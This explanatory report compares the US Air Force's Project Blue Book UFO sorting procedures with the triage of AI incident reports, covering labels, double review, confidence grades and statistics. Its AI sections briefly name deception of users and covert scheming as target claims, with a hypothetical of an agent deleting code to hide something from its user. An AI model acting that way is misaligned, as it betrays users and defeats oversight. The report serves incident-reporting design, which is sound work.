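# Project Blue Book as a model for sorting AI incident reports

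## What was Project Blue Book, and what is an AI incident report?

Project Blue Book was the United States Air Force's programme for investigating reports of unidentified flying objects (UFOs). It ran from March 1952 to December 1969 at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base near Dayton, Ohio. Blue Book and two smaller predecessors logged 12,618 sightings between 1947 and 1969. The Air Force attributed most to things like stars, aircraft and balloons, and left 701 unidentified.

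An AI incident report is an account of an event where an artificial intelligence system may have caused harm, or nearly did. The people who collect these reports have a job like Blue Book's. They receive more reports than they can look into closely, and among the ordinary failures there may be a case that matters far more, such as an AI system that deliberately deceived the person using it. So they need triage, a quick first sorting in which they decide which reports to close, which to leave waiting and which to investigate. No published work appears to compare Blue Book with AI incident reporting at length, so this report draws on separate literatures about UFO investigation and AI incidents, and the links between them are inference.

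### From the Arnold sighting to Blue Book

On 24 June 1947, Kenneth Arnold, a private pilot from Idaho, was searching for the wreck of a Marine Corps transport plane near Mount Rainier in Washington State when he saw nine objects flying in formation. He estimated their speed at about 1,700 miles per hour, much faster than any aircraft of the time. According to Origins' *The Air Force Investigation into UFOs*, an Ohio State University history, Arnold told reporters that the objects moved "like a saucer if you skip it across the water". Newspapers shortened this to "flying saucer". Two weeks later the Army announced that it had recovered a "flying disk" in New Mexico, then said the next day that the object was a weather balloon. People began watching the sky, and over the next few years they reported hundreds of sightings.

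The government worried more about Soviet aircraft than about visitors from space. *Public Interest in UFOs Persists 50 Years After Project Blue Book Termination* (Marker, 2019) dates the formal response to 30 December 1947, when the Air Force Chief of Staff ordered a project to gather and evaluate sightings that might bear on national security. This became Project Sign, which did most of its work in 1948. According to the *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024), from the All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office, the Pentagon's present-day successor to Blue Book, Sign's staff reviewed American intelligence on German wartime aircraft in case the Soviets had captured some of the designs. Sign evaluated 243 reports and concluded in February 1949 that "no definite and conclusive evidence is yet available" to settle whether the objects were real aircraft of some unknown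 type. According to a single source, Sign's staff had drafted a paper in 1948 calling the objects "interplanetary", and the Chief of Staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, rejected it for lack of proof. The 2024 report treats this story as unsubstantiated.

Project Grudge took over in February 1949 and evaluated 244 reports. It concluded, much more firmly than its predecessor, that people had misread natural phenomena and man-made aircraft, or had made things up. Grudge's report also recommended cutting the project back because its existence fed a "war hysteria" among the public, and the Air Force followed with a publicity campaign to persuade people that UFOs were nothing out of the ordinary. Marker says Grudge ended in August 1949, the month in which the Air Force announced its conclusions, while the All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office gives 27 December. The Air Force went on collecting reports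 afterwards through its normal intelligence channels.

In October 1951 the Air Force revived Grudge under Captain Edward Ruppelt, who thought both earlier efforts had gone wrong. Ruppelt wanted no "wild speculation". He warned his staff that he would remove anyone "too pro or too con" about an off-world origin, and by his own account he fired three people. He also let his investigators file a case as "unknown", which the first Grudge had not allowed, hoping they would stop forcing an answer onto every report. In March 1952 Major General Charles Cabell, the Air Force's director of intelligence, established Project Blue Book and Ruppelt became its first head.

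### Aims, staff and official results

Project Blue Book was meant to determine whether UFOs threatened the security of the United States and whether they offered scientific information or advanced technology that researchers could use, according to an Air Force statement printed in the House Committee on Armed Services' *Unidentified Flying Objects* (1966), the record of a congressional hearing. To do this, Blue Book tried to identify every sighting reported to the Air Force. The nearest air base made the first inquiries, and the Blue Book office took on whatever the base could not explain. The reports came from military and civilian pilots, weather observers, amateur astronomers, business people and housewives.

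Project Blue Book had a very small staff for its workload. A committee of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board reviewed the project in February 1966 and found one officer, a sergeant and a secretary. The office had received nearly 900 reports in the previous year, or about 17 a week. It could call on Air Force laboratories and outside scientists, chiefly the astronomer J. Allen Hynek, but the committee described the project's resources as "quite limited".

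The official totals are 12,618 sightings and 701 unidentified, or about 5.6%. The Department of the Navy's *UFO Fact Sheet* (1999) reproduces the Air Force's year-by-year table, which begins in 1947, so the totals include Sign and Grudge as well as Blue Book. The table dates 843 of the sightings to before 1952, and 303 of the 701 unidentified cases to 1952 alone.

A more serious problem is the figure people usually derive from these two. The fact sheet gives 11,917 as the number of sightings for which the Air Force found an ordinary cause, but that is just 12,618 minus 701. It therefore includes every case in which the Air Force lacked the facts to reach a conclusion. By the tables in the hearing record, there were more than 1,200 such cases among the 6,817 sightings from 1953 through 1964. The Air Force therefore explained less than 94% of its cases, and the 701 are only the ones it failed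 to explain despite thinking it had enough information.

Blue Book closed after a University of Colorado study, under the physicist Edward Condon, found little scientific value in continuing and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences endorsed that finding. Secretary of the Air Force Robert Seamans announced the end on 17 December 1969. The Air Force's own fact sheet, which the National Archives' *Project BLUE BOOK* reproduces, lists three conclusions:

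- No UFO that the Air Force had investigated ever showed signs of being a threat to national security.
- Nobody had submitted or discovered evidence that the unidentified sightings involved technology or principles beyond the science of the day.
- Nor was there evidence that the unidentified sightings were vehicles from another planet.

Of the three conclusions, only the one about national security covers all the reports. The other two concern the unidentified cases, and both are statements that there was no evidence. Nothing since has overturned them. The All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office later reviewed every official American investigation since 1945 and found that none had confirmed a sighting as extraterrestrial technology.

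### What counts as an AI incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Two definitions matter most here because each governs a large public collection.

The AI Incident Database is an online archive that accepts submissions from the public. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and "where an AI system is implicated". The definition says "alleged" because the database records what public sources claim, and its editors do not try to rule on every factual dispute. A system is not "implicated" if the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, and such an event does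 not belong in the database even when an AI company is involved. "Near harm" means that the system set off a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone, but something outside the system stopped it. The guide's example is a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not qualify.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, separates AI incidents from AI hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to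 an incident. Under these definitions, the case of the robot whose power the worker cut would be a hazard, though the AI Incident Database would enter it as an incident. Anyone comparing counts from the two collections has to allow for this difference.

A report is also different from the incident it describes. It is one person's account of the event, which may have many reports or none. Atherton and McGregor give the example of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a bankruptcy case. The incident is the filing of the motion, and a newspaper story and a later court document about it would be two reports of the same incident. If a colleague had caught the errors while the motion was still a private draft, the database would normally not have recorded an incident.

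Blue Book counted in a similar way, at least in principle. Marker describes each case file as covering one sighting or a group of closely related ones, so the 12,618 "reports" are closer to incidents than to individual witness accounts.

Users and victims report AI incidents, as do the companies that build or run the systems. Laws in the European Union and California oblige some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, though *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes these duties as narrow and fragmented. Most entries in the public databases come from journalists, which skews the collections towards sudden, dramatic events covered in English. Researchers add findings from tests. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage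 it, they found twelve matching entries for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts covering many conversations at once. They estimated that the twelve entries together represented between 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations. A Blue Book case was usually a person's sighting of something in the sky, while an entry in an AI database can be a death, an experiment or a company's statistic about its own users.

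### Explained, unexplained and genuine

Sorting cases like these requires three labels that people often confuse. A case is *explained* when investigators have identified a cause to some stated standard of confidence. It is *unexplained* when they have investigated and found no cause that fits. It is *genuine* when the evidence positively shows it to be an instance of the target claim, which is the hypothesis the sorting is meant to detect. Blue Book's target claims were that a sighting was a foreign aircraft over the United States or a craft beyond known technology. For AI incidents, a target claim might be that a system deceived its user, or that it schemed, meaning it covertly pursued goals its developers did not intend.

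A report can describe real harm without being "genuine" in this sense. The faulty bankruptcy motion burdened a court and the parties to the case, but it has been explained, and nothing about it suggests an AI system with designs of its own. An unexplained case also doesn't become genuine just because it stays open for a long time. A light that nobody can match to a planet or an aircraft remains unexplained until somebody produces evidence of what it was. The scientists whom the CIA convened in January 1953 to review the UFO files gave weight to the fact that no unexplained sighting had ever led to the recovery of any "hardware".

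The same gap appears in AI cases. Among recent harms, Wei and Heim list an AI system that "accidentally" deleted all of a company's code. The word "accidentally" is already an explanation. The case would be explained if the system's logs showed that it had misread an instruction, and genuine if they showed that it had deleted the code to hide something from its user. (A genuine case has an explanation too, the one the sorters were looking for.) If nobody had kept the logs, the right label would be *insufficient information*, which is for reports that lack the facts needed to decide.

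Blue Book had a version of that last label. The Air Force's 1966 statement to the House Committee on Armed Services lists three categories for Blue Book's evaluations. "Identified" meant that investigators had enough specific information for a positive identification or explanation. "Insufficient data" meant that the report lacked something essential, such as the time of the sighting or its position in the sky. "Unidentified" meant that the report seemed to contain everything needed to suggest an explanation, but the object or its motion matched nothing known.

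Project Blue Book had no category for a confirmed extraordinary case. Read literally, its scheme would have put a Soviet bomber that investigators had positively recognised under "identified", along with Venus and weather balloons. A craft of unknown technology could only have been classed as "unidentified". The Air Force invited anyone with evidence of extraterrestrial vehicles to send it in for analysis, but in that statement the Air Force did not say what evidence would be enough or what it would call a case that had it.

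## How did Blue Book decide whether a sighting was explained?

*Project Blue Book Special Report No. 14* (1955) contains Blue Book's best documented sorting procedure. The report came from the Air Technical Intelligence Center, the Air Force office at Wright-Patterson that tracked foreign aircraft and missiles and also ran Blue Book. According to a popular history by Enigma Labs, a website about UFO sightings, Ruppelt approached the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Columbus, Ohio, in December 1951, and it took on a statistical study of the Air Force's files. The study team expected about 1,300 reports but ended up with roughly 4,000 because of a wave of sightings in 1952. The reports covered sightings from June 1947 to December 1952.

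The team defined a "flying saucer" as a novel airborne phenomenon that the scientific knowledge of the "Free World" could not readily explain. This covered intruding aircraft and natural or psychological phenomena that nobody yet understood, as well as visitors from space. The team's main aim was to estimate how likely it was that any of the reports described a flying saucer in this sense. To do that, it had to identify every case in the same way, and the Air Technical Intelligence Center warned that inconsistent evaluations "would have invalidated any conclusions".

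### Turning stories into answers

Reports reached the team through military channels, in letters from civilians, and on questionnaires the Center mailed to some of the letter-writers. The reports ranged from a few sentences to thousands of words. Some witnesses reported a day after the sighting and others several years later.

Some reports never reached Blue Book. In *The Report on Unidentified Flying Objects*, Ruppelt (1956) describes a fighter pilot who chased a round, flat object in the summer of 1952 and fired at it. His squadron commander accused him of cracking up, and his superiors decided not to send the report to Blue Book and ordered it destroyed. The base's intelligence officer saved one copy, showed it to Ruppelt and later burned it. Ruppelt's book is the only source for this story, but it is a reminder that people at the bases sorted reports before Blue Book did.

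The team's consultants wrote three versions of the questionnaire. The first, a data sheet of 28 questions, let the team start breaking old reports into separate facts. It covered the date, time and place, the direction the witness faced, and the object's colour, shape and motion. One sketch showed the sun and moon at their correct relative size, and the witness drew the object next to them.

The second version had 30 questions and added a scale for the witness's confidence, from "certain" to "just a guess". The Center tried it out on people who had reported sightings, and a consulting psychologist analysed 168 of the first 300 forms returned in July and August 1952. The consultants used that analysis to write the final version, the *U.S. Air Force Technical Information Sheet*, which had 42 questions and a page for a written summary.

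Some of the changes were improvements. On the second form, witnesses had to say which familiar object, from a pea to an airship, was about the same *actual* size as the thing they saw. Nobody can judge that for a light at an unknown distance. On the final form, witnesses could still guess the actual size, but they also had to compare the object with something held at arm's length, from the head of a pin to a basketball. This comparison gives the angle the object covered in the sky, which a witness can estimate without knowing its distance. Witnesses also had to say whether they thought they could estimate speed and distance before giving any numbers.

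Only about 1,000 witnesses returned a questionnaire, so for most of the 4,000 reports the analysts had to get the answers from letters, teletype messages and military forms that other people had written for other purposes.

### Extracting facts and rating the witness

Scientists and engineers then evaluated each report, starting with the facts they could work out from the witness's impressions. One was angular velocity, the number of degrees of sky an object crosses per second. Someone watching a light at night cannot tell whether it is small, near and slow or large, distant and fast, but its starting point, end point and the time between them are enough to calculate its angular velocity.

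The analysts rejected about 800 reports, or roughly one in five, because they could extract no usable facts from them. Most of these reports were extremely vague, and the rest were self-contradictory.

These 800 reports received no label and were left out of the percentages, so the study understates how often the evidence was too poor to use. According to Enigma Labs, the team labeled 9.3% of the reports it kept "insufficient information." If the rejected reports are included, more than a quarter of all the reports the team received lacked enough usable facts.

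The analysts next rated the reliability of both the observer and the report. They considered the witness's occupation, age and training, whether the parts of the story agreed with each other, how complete the report was, and how well the witness seemed to report facts. From highest to lowest, the grades were "complete", "quite", "fair", "doubtful", "poor" and "not" reliable, with a separate code for cases the analyst couldn't judge. The team later combined the two ratings into four groups. A case was "excellent" only if the observer and the report both received one of the top two grades.

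Under the written procedure, these ratings did not determine the identification, so an excellent witness's sighting could be identified as a balloon and a poor witness's could remain "unknown". That was sensible, since careful people also misidentify things in the sky. The weak point is that the analysts judged a witness's "attitude" partly from how they described the sighting, so a strange story might have lowered the witness's rating.

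### The punched cards

The team transferred each report to an IBM punched card, where the digit in each column recorded one fact. In the speed column, for example, 0 meant hovering, 1 meant less than 100 miles per hour, 2 meant 100 to 400, and 3 meant more than 400. An extra punch could qualify the digit, and in the column for the final identification it meant "probably". A machine could then sort all the cards by colour, duration, location or any other column.

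The master code was supposed to include every factor that might help to identify an object, but it left out manoeuvres. The team had assumed that the other entries together would show how an object had moved. By the time they saw that manoeuvres needed their own code, it was no longer practical to go back through all the reports. The revised list of columns includes "Maneuvers" but gives no codes for it.

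When the team reviewed the cases it had labelled "unknown", it found that it had given all but about 40 of them that label solely because the reported manoeuvres matched no known object. The cards do not record manoeuvres, so nobody can check those decisions without returning to the original files.

### Ten categories and two grades of certainty

The evaluators could choose from ten identifications. Five covered things that are often in the air: balloons, aircraft, astronomical bodies (including meteors), birds, and clouds or dust. "Light phenomenon" was for rarer effects such as mirages and sun dogs (bright spots beside the sun). "Other" included kites, fireworks, flares, rockets and small tornadoes. "Psychological manifestations" was for cases where the witness had certainly seen something but had obviously exaggerated it, perhaps out of religious fanaticism or a wish for publicity.

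The remaining two, "insufficient information" and "unknown", meant much the same as in the Air Force's 1966 statement to Congress, but the Air Technical Intelligence Center distinguished them more carefully. "Insufficient information" also covered reports whose data were too doubtful to support an identification. The sighting might have been any of several ordinary things, and the report contained no authenticated information that could rule them all out. In an "unknown", the object and its manoeuvres did not fit the pattern of anything known.

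A sighting was classed as "unknown" rather than "insufficient information" if the report contained something that conflicted with the ordinary explanations. A report of a light with no recorded time or direction doesn't conflict with any of them, so it belonged under "insufficient information". The Center insisted that evaluators had not used that category as a convenient place to dispose of "poor unknowns".

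However, in its statistics the team counted every case that wasn't an "unknown" as a "known", including reports with insufficient information. The Air Force's later figure of 11,917 explained sightings has the same flaw.

The evaluators tried to match each sighting against aircraft flight plans, records of balloon releases, weather conditions and an astronomical almanac. They graded an identification "certain" if they thought it had a better than 95% chance of being correct, and "doubtful" if they thought the chance was better than even. The Center called the 95% figure a "rule-of-thumb", and nobody calculated a probability for individual cases. A sighting identified as a "doubtful" balloon still counted as a balloon, even if the evaluator thought there was a 40% chance that it was something else.

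Evaluators could not grade an "unknown" or "insufficient information" verdict as "certain" or "doubtful". Enigma Labs mistakenly reports that they rated 100% of the unknowns "certain", probably because the study's tables list every unknown in the "certain" column and show a zero under "doubtful".

### The decision rule

Two people looked at every case, and sometimes many more did. The procedure ran as follows:

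1. The person who transcribed the report made a preliminary identification.
2. Later, four people met at the Center for an identification conference. Two came from the Center and two from the study's panel of consultants. One of the four studied the original report and decided what the object was. Nobody referred to any identification that the Center had made before the study.
3. If this decision matched the preliminary identification, the case was finished, unless the decision was "unknown".
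4. If the two identifications differed, everyone at the conference considered the report until they reached a group decision.
5. If the evaluator thought the case was "unknown", the group also had to decide, whatever the preliminary identification had been.
6. If the group could not decide within a reasonable time, it set the report aside and later asked certain members of the wider panel for their opinions.
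7. If people still disagreed after that, the case became "unknown".

No single evaluator could declare a case unknown. The Air Technical Intelligence Center required a group decision but did not say it had to be unanimous, and step 7 put a case among the unknowns because people could not agree. Popular accounts often describe the rule differently. Enigma Labs, for example, is only partly right when it writes that an unknown "required agreement from four analysts". People who find the unknowns impressive like this version because it makes the label sound very hard to earn.

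Step 7 sets the default label, which a case receives when the evaluators are unsure or can't agree. If half the evaluators were convinced that an object was a balloon and the other half that it was an aircraft, and neither side gave way, the case became "unknown", even though all of them thought the object was something ordinary. By the Center's own definitions, the case belonged under "insufficient information", as a report that "could have been one of several known objects".

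The cards had a column for the final identification but none for how the evaluators reached it, so nobody can now tell from them how many sightings became unknowns because the evaluators couldn't agree. The number may be small, since four people can usually reach some agreement. Still, the 434 presumed objects that the study labelled "unknown" include both cases that the group judged to fit no known explanation and cases on which it never reached a judgement.

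However, the workload gave a tired evaluator with a large pile of reports some reason to settle for a plausible balloon. Two matching identifications were enough to close a case as a balloon, while an unknown took up the whole conference's time. There is no evidence that evaluators did settle this way, but the rule did nothing to prevent it, because it treated two matching guesses the same as two proven identifications.

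The code sheets biased the first reading in the same direction. The team's original list of codes for preliminary identifications has no entry for "unknown" or "insufficient information". The list for final identifications has both, in place of "rocket or missile" and "electromagnetic phenomenon". If the first readers kept to the sheet, they had to name some kind of cause for every report. A final verdict of "insufficient information" would then never match the preliminary one, so all of those cases would also have gone to the group.

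### Reports, sightings and objects

Several people may report the same light, so the team kept three different counts.

| Count | Number | What one entry represents |
|---|---|---|
| All sightings | 3,201 | One report from one observer |
| Unit sightings | 2,554 | One sighting, even if several people who saw it together sent reports |
| Object sightings | 2,199 | One presumed object or phenomenon, even if unconnected people reported it |

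The team began by removing duplicate paperwork, such as a teletype message and a military form that held the same person's account. It merged two documents only when it could prove they had the same source. It then grouped the reports of witnesses who knew of each other. Most sightings had a single report, but 322 had several, and those 322 accounted for 969 reports.

Grouping sightings by object took more judgement. The analysts compared the date, time, location, duration, bearing and direction of travel to infer which unconnected witnesses had probably seen the same thing. The Center considered the number of objects the proper basis for estimating the chance of unknown technology, since ten reports of one balloon describe only one object.

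The Air Technical Intelligence Center described its merging of sightings as conservative and wrote that any error would tend to reduce the number of phenomena. But in its own example, the analysts left several pairs of sightings separate because the evidence that each pair was the same object was inconclusive, which would make the count too high. They also used the identification as one of the clues for merging, so they were less likely to notice that two people had seen the same light if the evaluators had called it a balloon in one case and "unknown" in the other.

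Each surviving report received a number that preserved these links. In the study's example of six people reporting one sighting, the best report is numbered 1132.00 and the other five are 1132.01 to 1132.05. A separate incident number linked all the sightings of one object, so the team could count objects without discarding any individual accounts.

### One sighting from start to finish

In an invented case, a schoolteacher and her husband are driving through the Ohio countryside at 9.10 p.m. on 12 September 1952 when they see a white light cross 120 degrees of sky in two minutes. Both later fill in a questionnaire. A farmer twelve miles away, who has never met them, writes to the Center about a white light he saw at around the same time.

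An engineer gives the three reports temporary numbers and works out what facts he can. The light covered 120 degrees in 120 seconds, so its angular velocity was one degree per second, which is coded as "very slow". The teacher guesses that it was flying at 200 miles per hour, and the engineer enters a 2 for speed. The farmer's letter is short, but it is kept because it gives a time and a direction. If he had written only that he had seen a flying saucer, his letter would have been rejected, as 800 others were.

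The engineer rates the teacher as "quite" reliable and her report as "fair", which puts her case in the "good" group. He rates the farmer "fair" and his letter "doubtful", so that case goes in the "doubtful" group. He enters "aircraft" as the preliminary identification for all three reports.

Some weeks later, one of the four people at an identification conference picks up the teacher's original questionnaire. He finds a flight plan for an airliner that passed through that part of the sky at 9.11. There was no balloon release nearby, the night was clear, and the almanac shows no bright planet in the right place. He decides on "aircraft", finds that this matches the engineer's identification, and closes the case. Because of the flight plan, he marks it "certain". If he had known only that airliners often used the route, he would probably have chosen "doubtful". The other two reports have the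 same outcome.

The team now assigns permanent numbers. The teacher's report becomes 3120.00, her husband's 3120.01 and the farmer's 3127.00, and all three share an incident number. Together they count as three reports, two sightings and one object.

Suppose instead that all three witnesses had described the light making a sharp right-angled turn. The evaluator leans towards "unknown", so all four people at the conference have to discuss it. Two think the airliner banked and the witnesses misjudged the angle. The other two doubt that three people in two places would make the same mistake. They send the file to the consultants, who also disagree, and the case becomes "unknown".

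If the report had instead contained no turn and no date, the evaluators couldn't have looked up the flight plan, and nothing in the story would have conflicted with an airliner, so they would have labeled it "insufficient information". If an undated report did include the right-angled turn, and the evaluators accepted the turn as authentic, the definition of "insufficient information" would exclude the report. They would have to label it "unknown", even though the date might have let them explain the sighting.

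### What a designer can copy

Several parts of this procedure would suit almost any system for sorting reports, including reports of AI incidents. (The application to AI is inference, since the Air Force was only thinking about the sky.)

Separating reports from events is probably the easiest of Blue Book's practices to adopt. A database of AI incidents that counts only news stories will mostly measure publicity. Blue Book's numbering kept every account and still allowed a count of events. A designer could improve on it by grouping reports of the same event before anyone identifies the cause.

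Having two people identify each case is also worth the extra work, as long as the second person decides before seeing the first person's answer, as Blue Book's evaluators did. This catches slips and hasty guesses, but it is much less likely to catch mistakes that both people make. Blue Book's evaluators may have made the same mistakes because they worked from the same files and had similar training.

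A designer should record confidence too, because "aircraft, with a flight plan to match" and "probably an aircraft" are very different findings. Two grades are better than none, but the lower one covered everything from just over 50% to 95%. A numerical estimate would be more useful, recorded with the evidence for it and whether the evaluators disagreed. A record of disagreements would have let later readers separate Blue Book's disputed cases from those that the evaluators agreed fitted no explanation.

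The most valuable part of Blue Book's system is the distinction between "not enough data" and "does not fit". The first label calls for better records and the second for closer investigation. Published totals preserve this distinction only if they include rejected reports and don't count cases with insufficient information as solved. Disputed cases also need their own label, because Blue Book counted them as unknowns, which made them look like evidence of something strange.

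## What did the sorting find, and how reliable were the explanations?

Battelle's team explained about 69% of the 2,199 presumed objects in its study and labelled almost a fifth "unknown". The counts below come from the Project Blue Book Archive's copy of *Special Report No. 14*.

| Identification | Objects | Share of 2,199 |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical | 479 | 21.8% |
| Aircraft | 474 | 21.5% |
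| Unknown | 434 | 19.7% |
| Balloon | 339 | 15.4% |
| Insufficient information | 240 | 10.9% |
| Everything else (birds, clouds, mirages and so on) | 233 | 10.6% |

Many of the explanations were weak. The evaluators also identified about 69% of the 3,201 individual reports, but they marked only about 42% of all reports as "certain", meaning they thought the explanation was more than 95% likely to be right. They marked the other 27% as "doubtful". If one in four of the doubtful identifications was wrong, more than 200 reports had the wrong explanation. Most of those errors would have been harmless, such as calling an aircraft a balloon.

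### Better reports, more unknowns

The evaluators labelled about a third of the "excellent" reports unknown, but fewer than a fifth of the "poor" ones. (Some published summaries give 35% and 18%, others 33% and 17%.) People who find the unknowns impressive often cite this result. If the unknowns were just careless witnesses' mistakes, they should have been most common among the worst reports.

Part of the gap arises because vague reports tended to end up under "insufficient information" rather than "unknown". About 21% of the poor reports did, compared with 4% of the excellent ones. Without those cases, unknowns make up about 34% of the excellent reports and 22% of the poor ones, so the gap narrows but remains.

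A detailed report also gives the evaluators more facts to match. A witness who describes an aircraft's colour, speed, path and shape has four chances to get something wrong, and one bad mistake can lead the evaluators to wrongly rule out the aircraft. The ratings are decent evidence that the unknowns didn't come mainly from unreliable people, but much weaker evidence about what those people saw.

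### The chi-square tests

The team next compared the unknowns as a group with the knowns on six characteristics: colour, number of objects, shape, duration, speed and brightness. If the unknowns were the same mixture of balloons, aircraft and planets as the knowns, both groups should have had similar proportions of red lights, fast objects and so on.

The chi-square test measures how far two sets of proportions differ. There were 1,765 knowns (including the cases with insufficient information) and 434 unknowns, so the team scaled the knowns down to a total of 434. For each group within a characteristic, it then calculated

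$$\frac{(K-n)^2}{K}$$

where *K* is the scaled number of knowns and *n* is the number of unknowns. For example, 403 knowns had a reported speed above 400 miles per hour, which scales to 99. There were 145 unknowns in that group, so it contributes (99 − 145)² / 99, or about 21.4. Adding up the groups gives the chi-square for speed. If the two sets really had the same make-up, chance alone would push the total past the "1% threshold" only one time in a hundred.

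Five of the six characteristics passed the 1% threshold. The team noticed that astronomical objects accounted for every significant excess among the knowns. Of the 130 green objects among the knowns, for instance, 98 were astronomical, mostly green fireballs seen over the Southwest. Meteors and planets seemed easy to identify, so few were left among the unknowns. The team removed the astronomical cases, which left 1,286 knowns, and ran the tests again.

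| Characteristic | First test | 1% threshold | Retest | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 26.15 | 20.1 | 13.40 | 14.1 | 18.5 |
| Number of objects | 40.73 | 13.3 | 23.73 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Shape | 29.05 | 16.8 | 11.46 | 11.1 | 15.1 |
| Duration | 49.49 | 18.5 | 14.34 | 14.1 | 18.5 |
| Speed | 37.93 | 15.1 | 43.71 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Brightness | 5.85 | 15.1 | 10.68 | 9.5 | 13.3 |

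The fit improved for four characteristics and got worse for speed and brightness. The team called the results inconclusive.

The retest has two problems. A misplaced decimal point inflates the shape total, because one group contributes 1.76 when the team's own counts give 0.18. The correct total is about 9.9, below even the 5% threshold. The colour result looks unremarkable only because the team merged blue objects with "other" colours. There were 26 blue unknowns where the scaled knowns predict 10, but a shortage of "other" colours cancelled out the excess. Keeping blue separate raises the colour total to about 48, far above the 1% threshold.

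The team's formula also treats the knowns as an exact benchmark, although they are a sample subject to random variation. After allowing for that variation, the differences in duration and brightness are no longer significant at the 5% level, but those in number, speed and colour (with blue counted separately) are still significant at the 1% level. So the unknowns did differ from the non-astronomical knowns on about half of the characteristics.

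### What the difference means

Critics such as the physicist Bruce Maccabee say that the study's conclusions contradict its statistics, and they have a point. In its summary, the team reported "a low probability that these apparent similarities were significant", which is an obscure way of saying that the two groups were different. It then concluded that the data as a whole showed no "marked patterns or trends", and that it was "highly improbable" that any report described technology beyond the science of the day. The chi-square tests don't support that conclusion.

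They don't support the opposite one either. The team suggested two ordinary reasons for the difference. The witnesses' psychology or the atmosphere might have distorted the unknowns more than the knowns. Or, as the team thought more likely, the unknowns might contain the same kinds of object in different proportions, such as more aircraft and fewer balloons. The team could have tested this by looking for a mixture of knowns that matched the unknowns, but decided that the reports were too inaccurate for the result to mean anything.

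There is another reason, and it may be the most important. The evaluators had used the reported characteristics to decide which cases were unknown. A balloon can't fly at 600 miles per hour, so a witness who guessed that speed made "balloon" less likely and "unknown" more likely. The unknowns would then contain more fast objects even if every witness had seen a balloon and some had guessed badly. The team warned that all its results rested on what observers "thought and estimated", and speed was among the hardest things for them to judge. (Some of the fast unknowns were radar contacts, which the team suspected were ground targets reflected by a layer of warm air.)

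### The search for a flying saucer

With the statistics inconclusive, the team tried to build a model of a "flying saucer" from the best unknowns. It first went back to the 186 cases from daylight and twilight, when the sun was above the horizon or less than ten degrees below it. A panel of people who had already worked on the study re-examined 164 of them, now with extra information such as the sun's position.

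The panel found a possible ordinary cause for 57 of the 164 unknowns it re-examined, more than a third: 18 were possible aircraft, 20 were possible balloons and 19 were other things. Two of the 19 turned out to be mock suns, bright patches that ice crystals make beside the sun. The study's totals still count all 434 unknowns. The panel only scanned the night-time cases for good descriptions and didn't try to identify them.

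The study describes no similar review of the knowns, beyond spot checks during the original work. A second look at the unknowns alone can only reduce their number. The study doesn't show how many reports labeled "doubtful" balloons would have become unknowns under the same scrutiny.

The panel ended up with twelve "good unknowns" whose descriptions were detailed enough to draw, seven from daylight and twilight and five from the night. In one, two airline pilots flying before dawn on 24 July 1948 saw a wingless craft with two rows of lighted windows and a trail of fire about 50 feet long. In another, a musician driving to work in August 1952 stopped about 100 yards from an object hovering over a field. He described a man's head and shoulders behind a window, and a row of small propellers around the object's edge.

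To serve as a model, a case had to meet four conditions:

1. The object's shape and manoeuvres had to fit many of the other unknowns.
2. The observer and the report had to be reliable.
3. The report had to include details that the witness could have observed accurately and that ruled out anything familiar.
4. At least two good unknowns had to agree on the essentials.

Seven of the twelve failed one or more of the first three conditions or had no match among the others. The remaining five were all roughly disc-shaped but differed in their details. One was completely smooth, one had flaming jet pods, one had a fin, one had portholes underneath, and one had windows and propellers. The team decided it could not build a model and based much of its final conclusion on this failure.

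The failure is fair evidence against a single type of craft that many people had seen, but weaker evidence against several types, or against one rare type that a single witness described well. A DC-3 and a helicopter would also have failed the fourth condition. The team acknowledged that there might be several classes of object, but thought the possibility remote because it couldn't confirm even one. It also noted that some of the knowns had seemed just as bizarre before anyone identified them.

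### A test with a known answer

The best check on all this would be to show witnesses a known object and see what they report. The Soviet spacecraft Zond IV accidentally provided such a test on the evening of 3 March 1968, when it broke up re-entering the atmosphere and hundreds of Americans between Kentucky and Pennsylvania saw glowing fragments cross the sky. The North American air defence command soon identified the fragments. Project Blue Book's file contained 78 reports. *Processes of Perception, Conception, and Reporting*, Hartmann's chapter of the University of Colorado study, analysed the roughly 30 that were fairly complete.

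Many witnesses got the basics right. Twenty noted that there was no sound, twelve described straight, steady motion, and twelve suggested a meteor or a re-entry. But 17 called the fragments a "formation", which suggests that somebody was steering them, and 13 put them less than 20 miles away. Seven said they were shaped like a rocket, cigar or saucer, though the fragments were so far away that they were practically points of light. Three people reported windows, and one of the three thought the fuselage had a "riveted together look".

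Hartmann called the tendency to see a solid body around separate lights the "airship effect". The craft that the pilots reported in 1948, with its lighted windows and fiery tail, is a lot like the one these witnesses described after seeing burning debris. The reported windows are therefore weak evidence of a craft, though the similarity doesn't prove that the pilots saw a meteor.

Hartmann also found that the witnesses who thought they had seen something extraordinary wrote the longest and most detailed reports, but also the least accurate ones. Those who recognised a re-entry often saw no reason to write, and investigators recovered some of their accounts only by asking for them later. He called this the "excitedness effect". Blue Book's evaluators gave credit for completeness when they rated reliability, so they may have rewarded excitement as well as care.

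About a quarter of the Zond IV reports pointed directly to a re-entry, about a quarter were misleading, and the rest had too little detail to tell either way. Hartmann judged that someone familiar with re-entries could have identified the re-entry from the full set of reports. But a typical UFO case has only a handful of witnesses, and an investigator with three or four of the misleading reports would probably have got it wrong.

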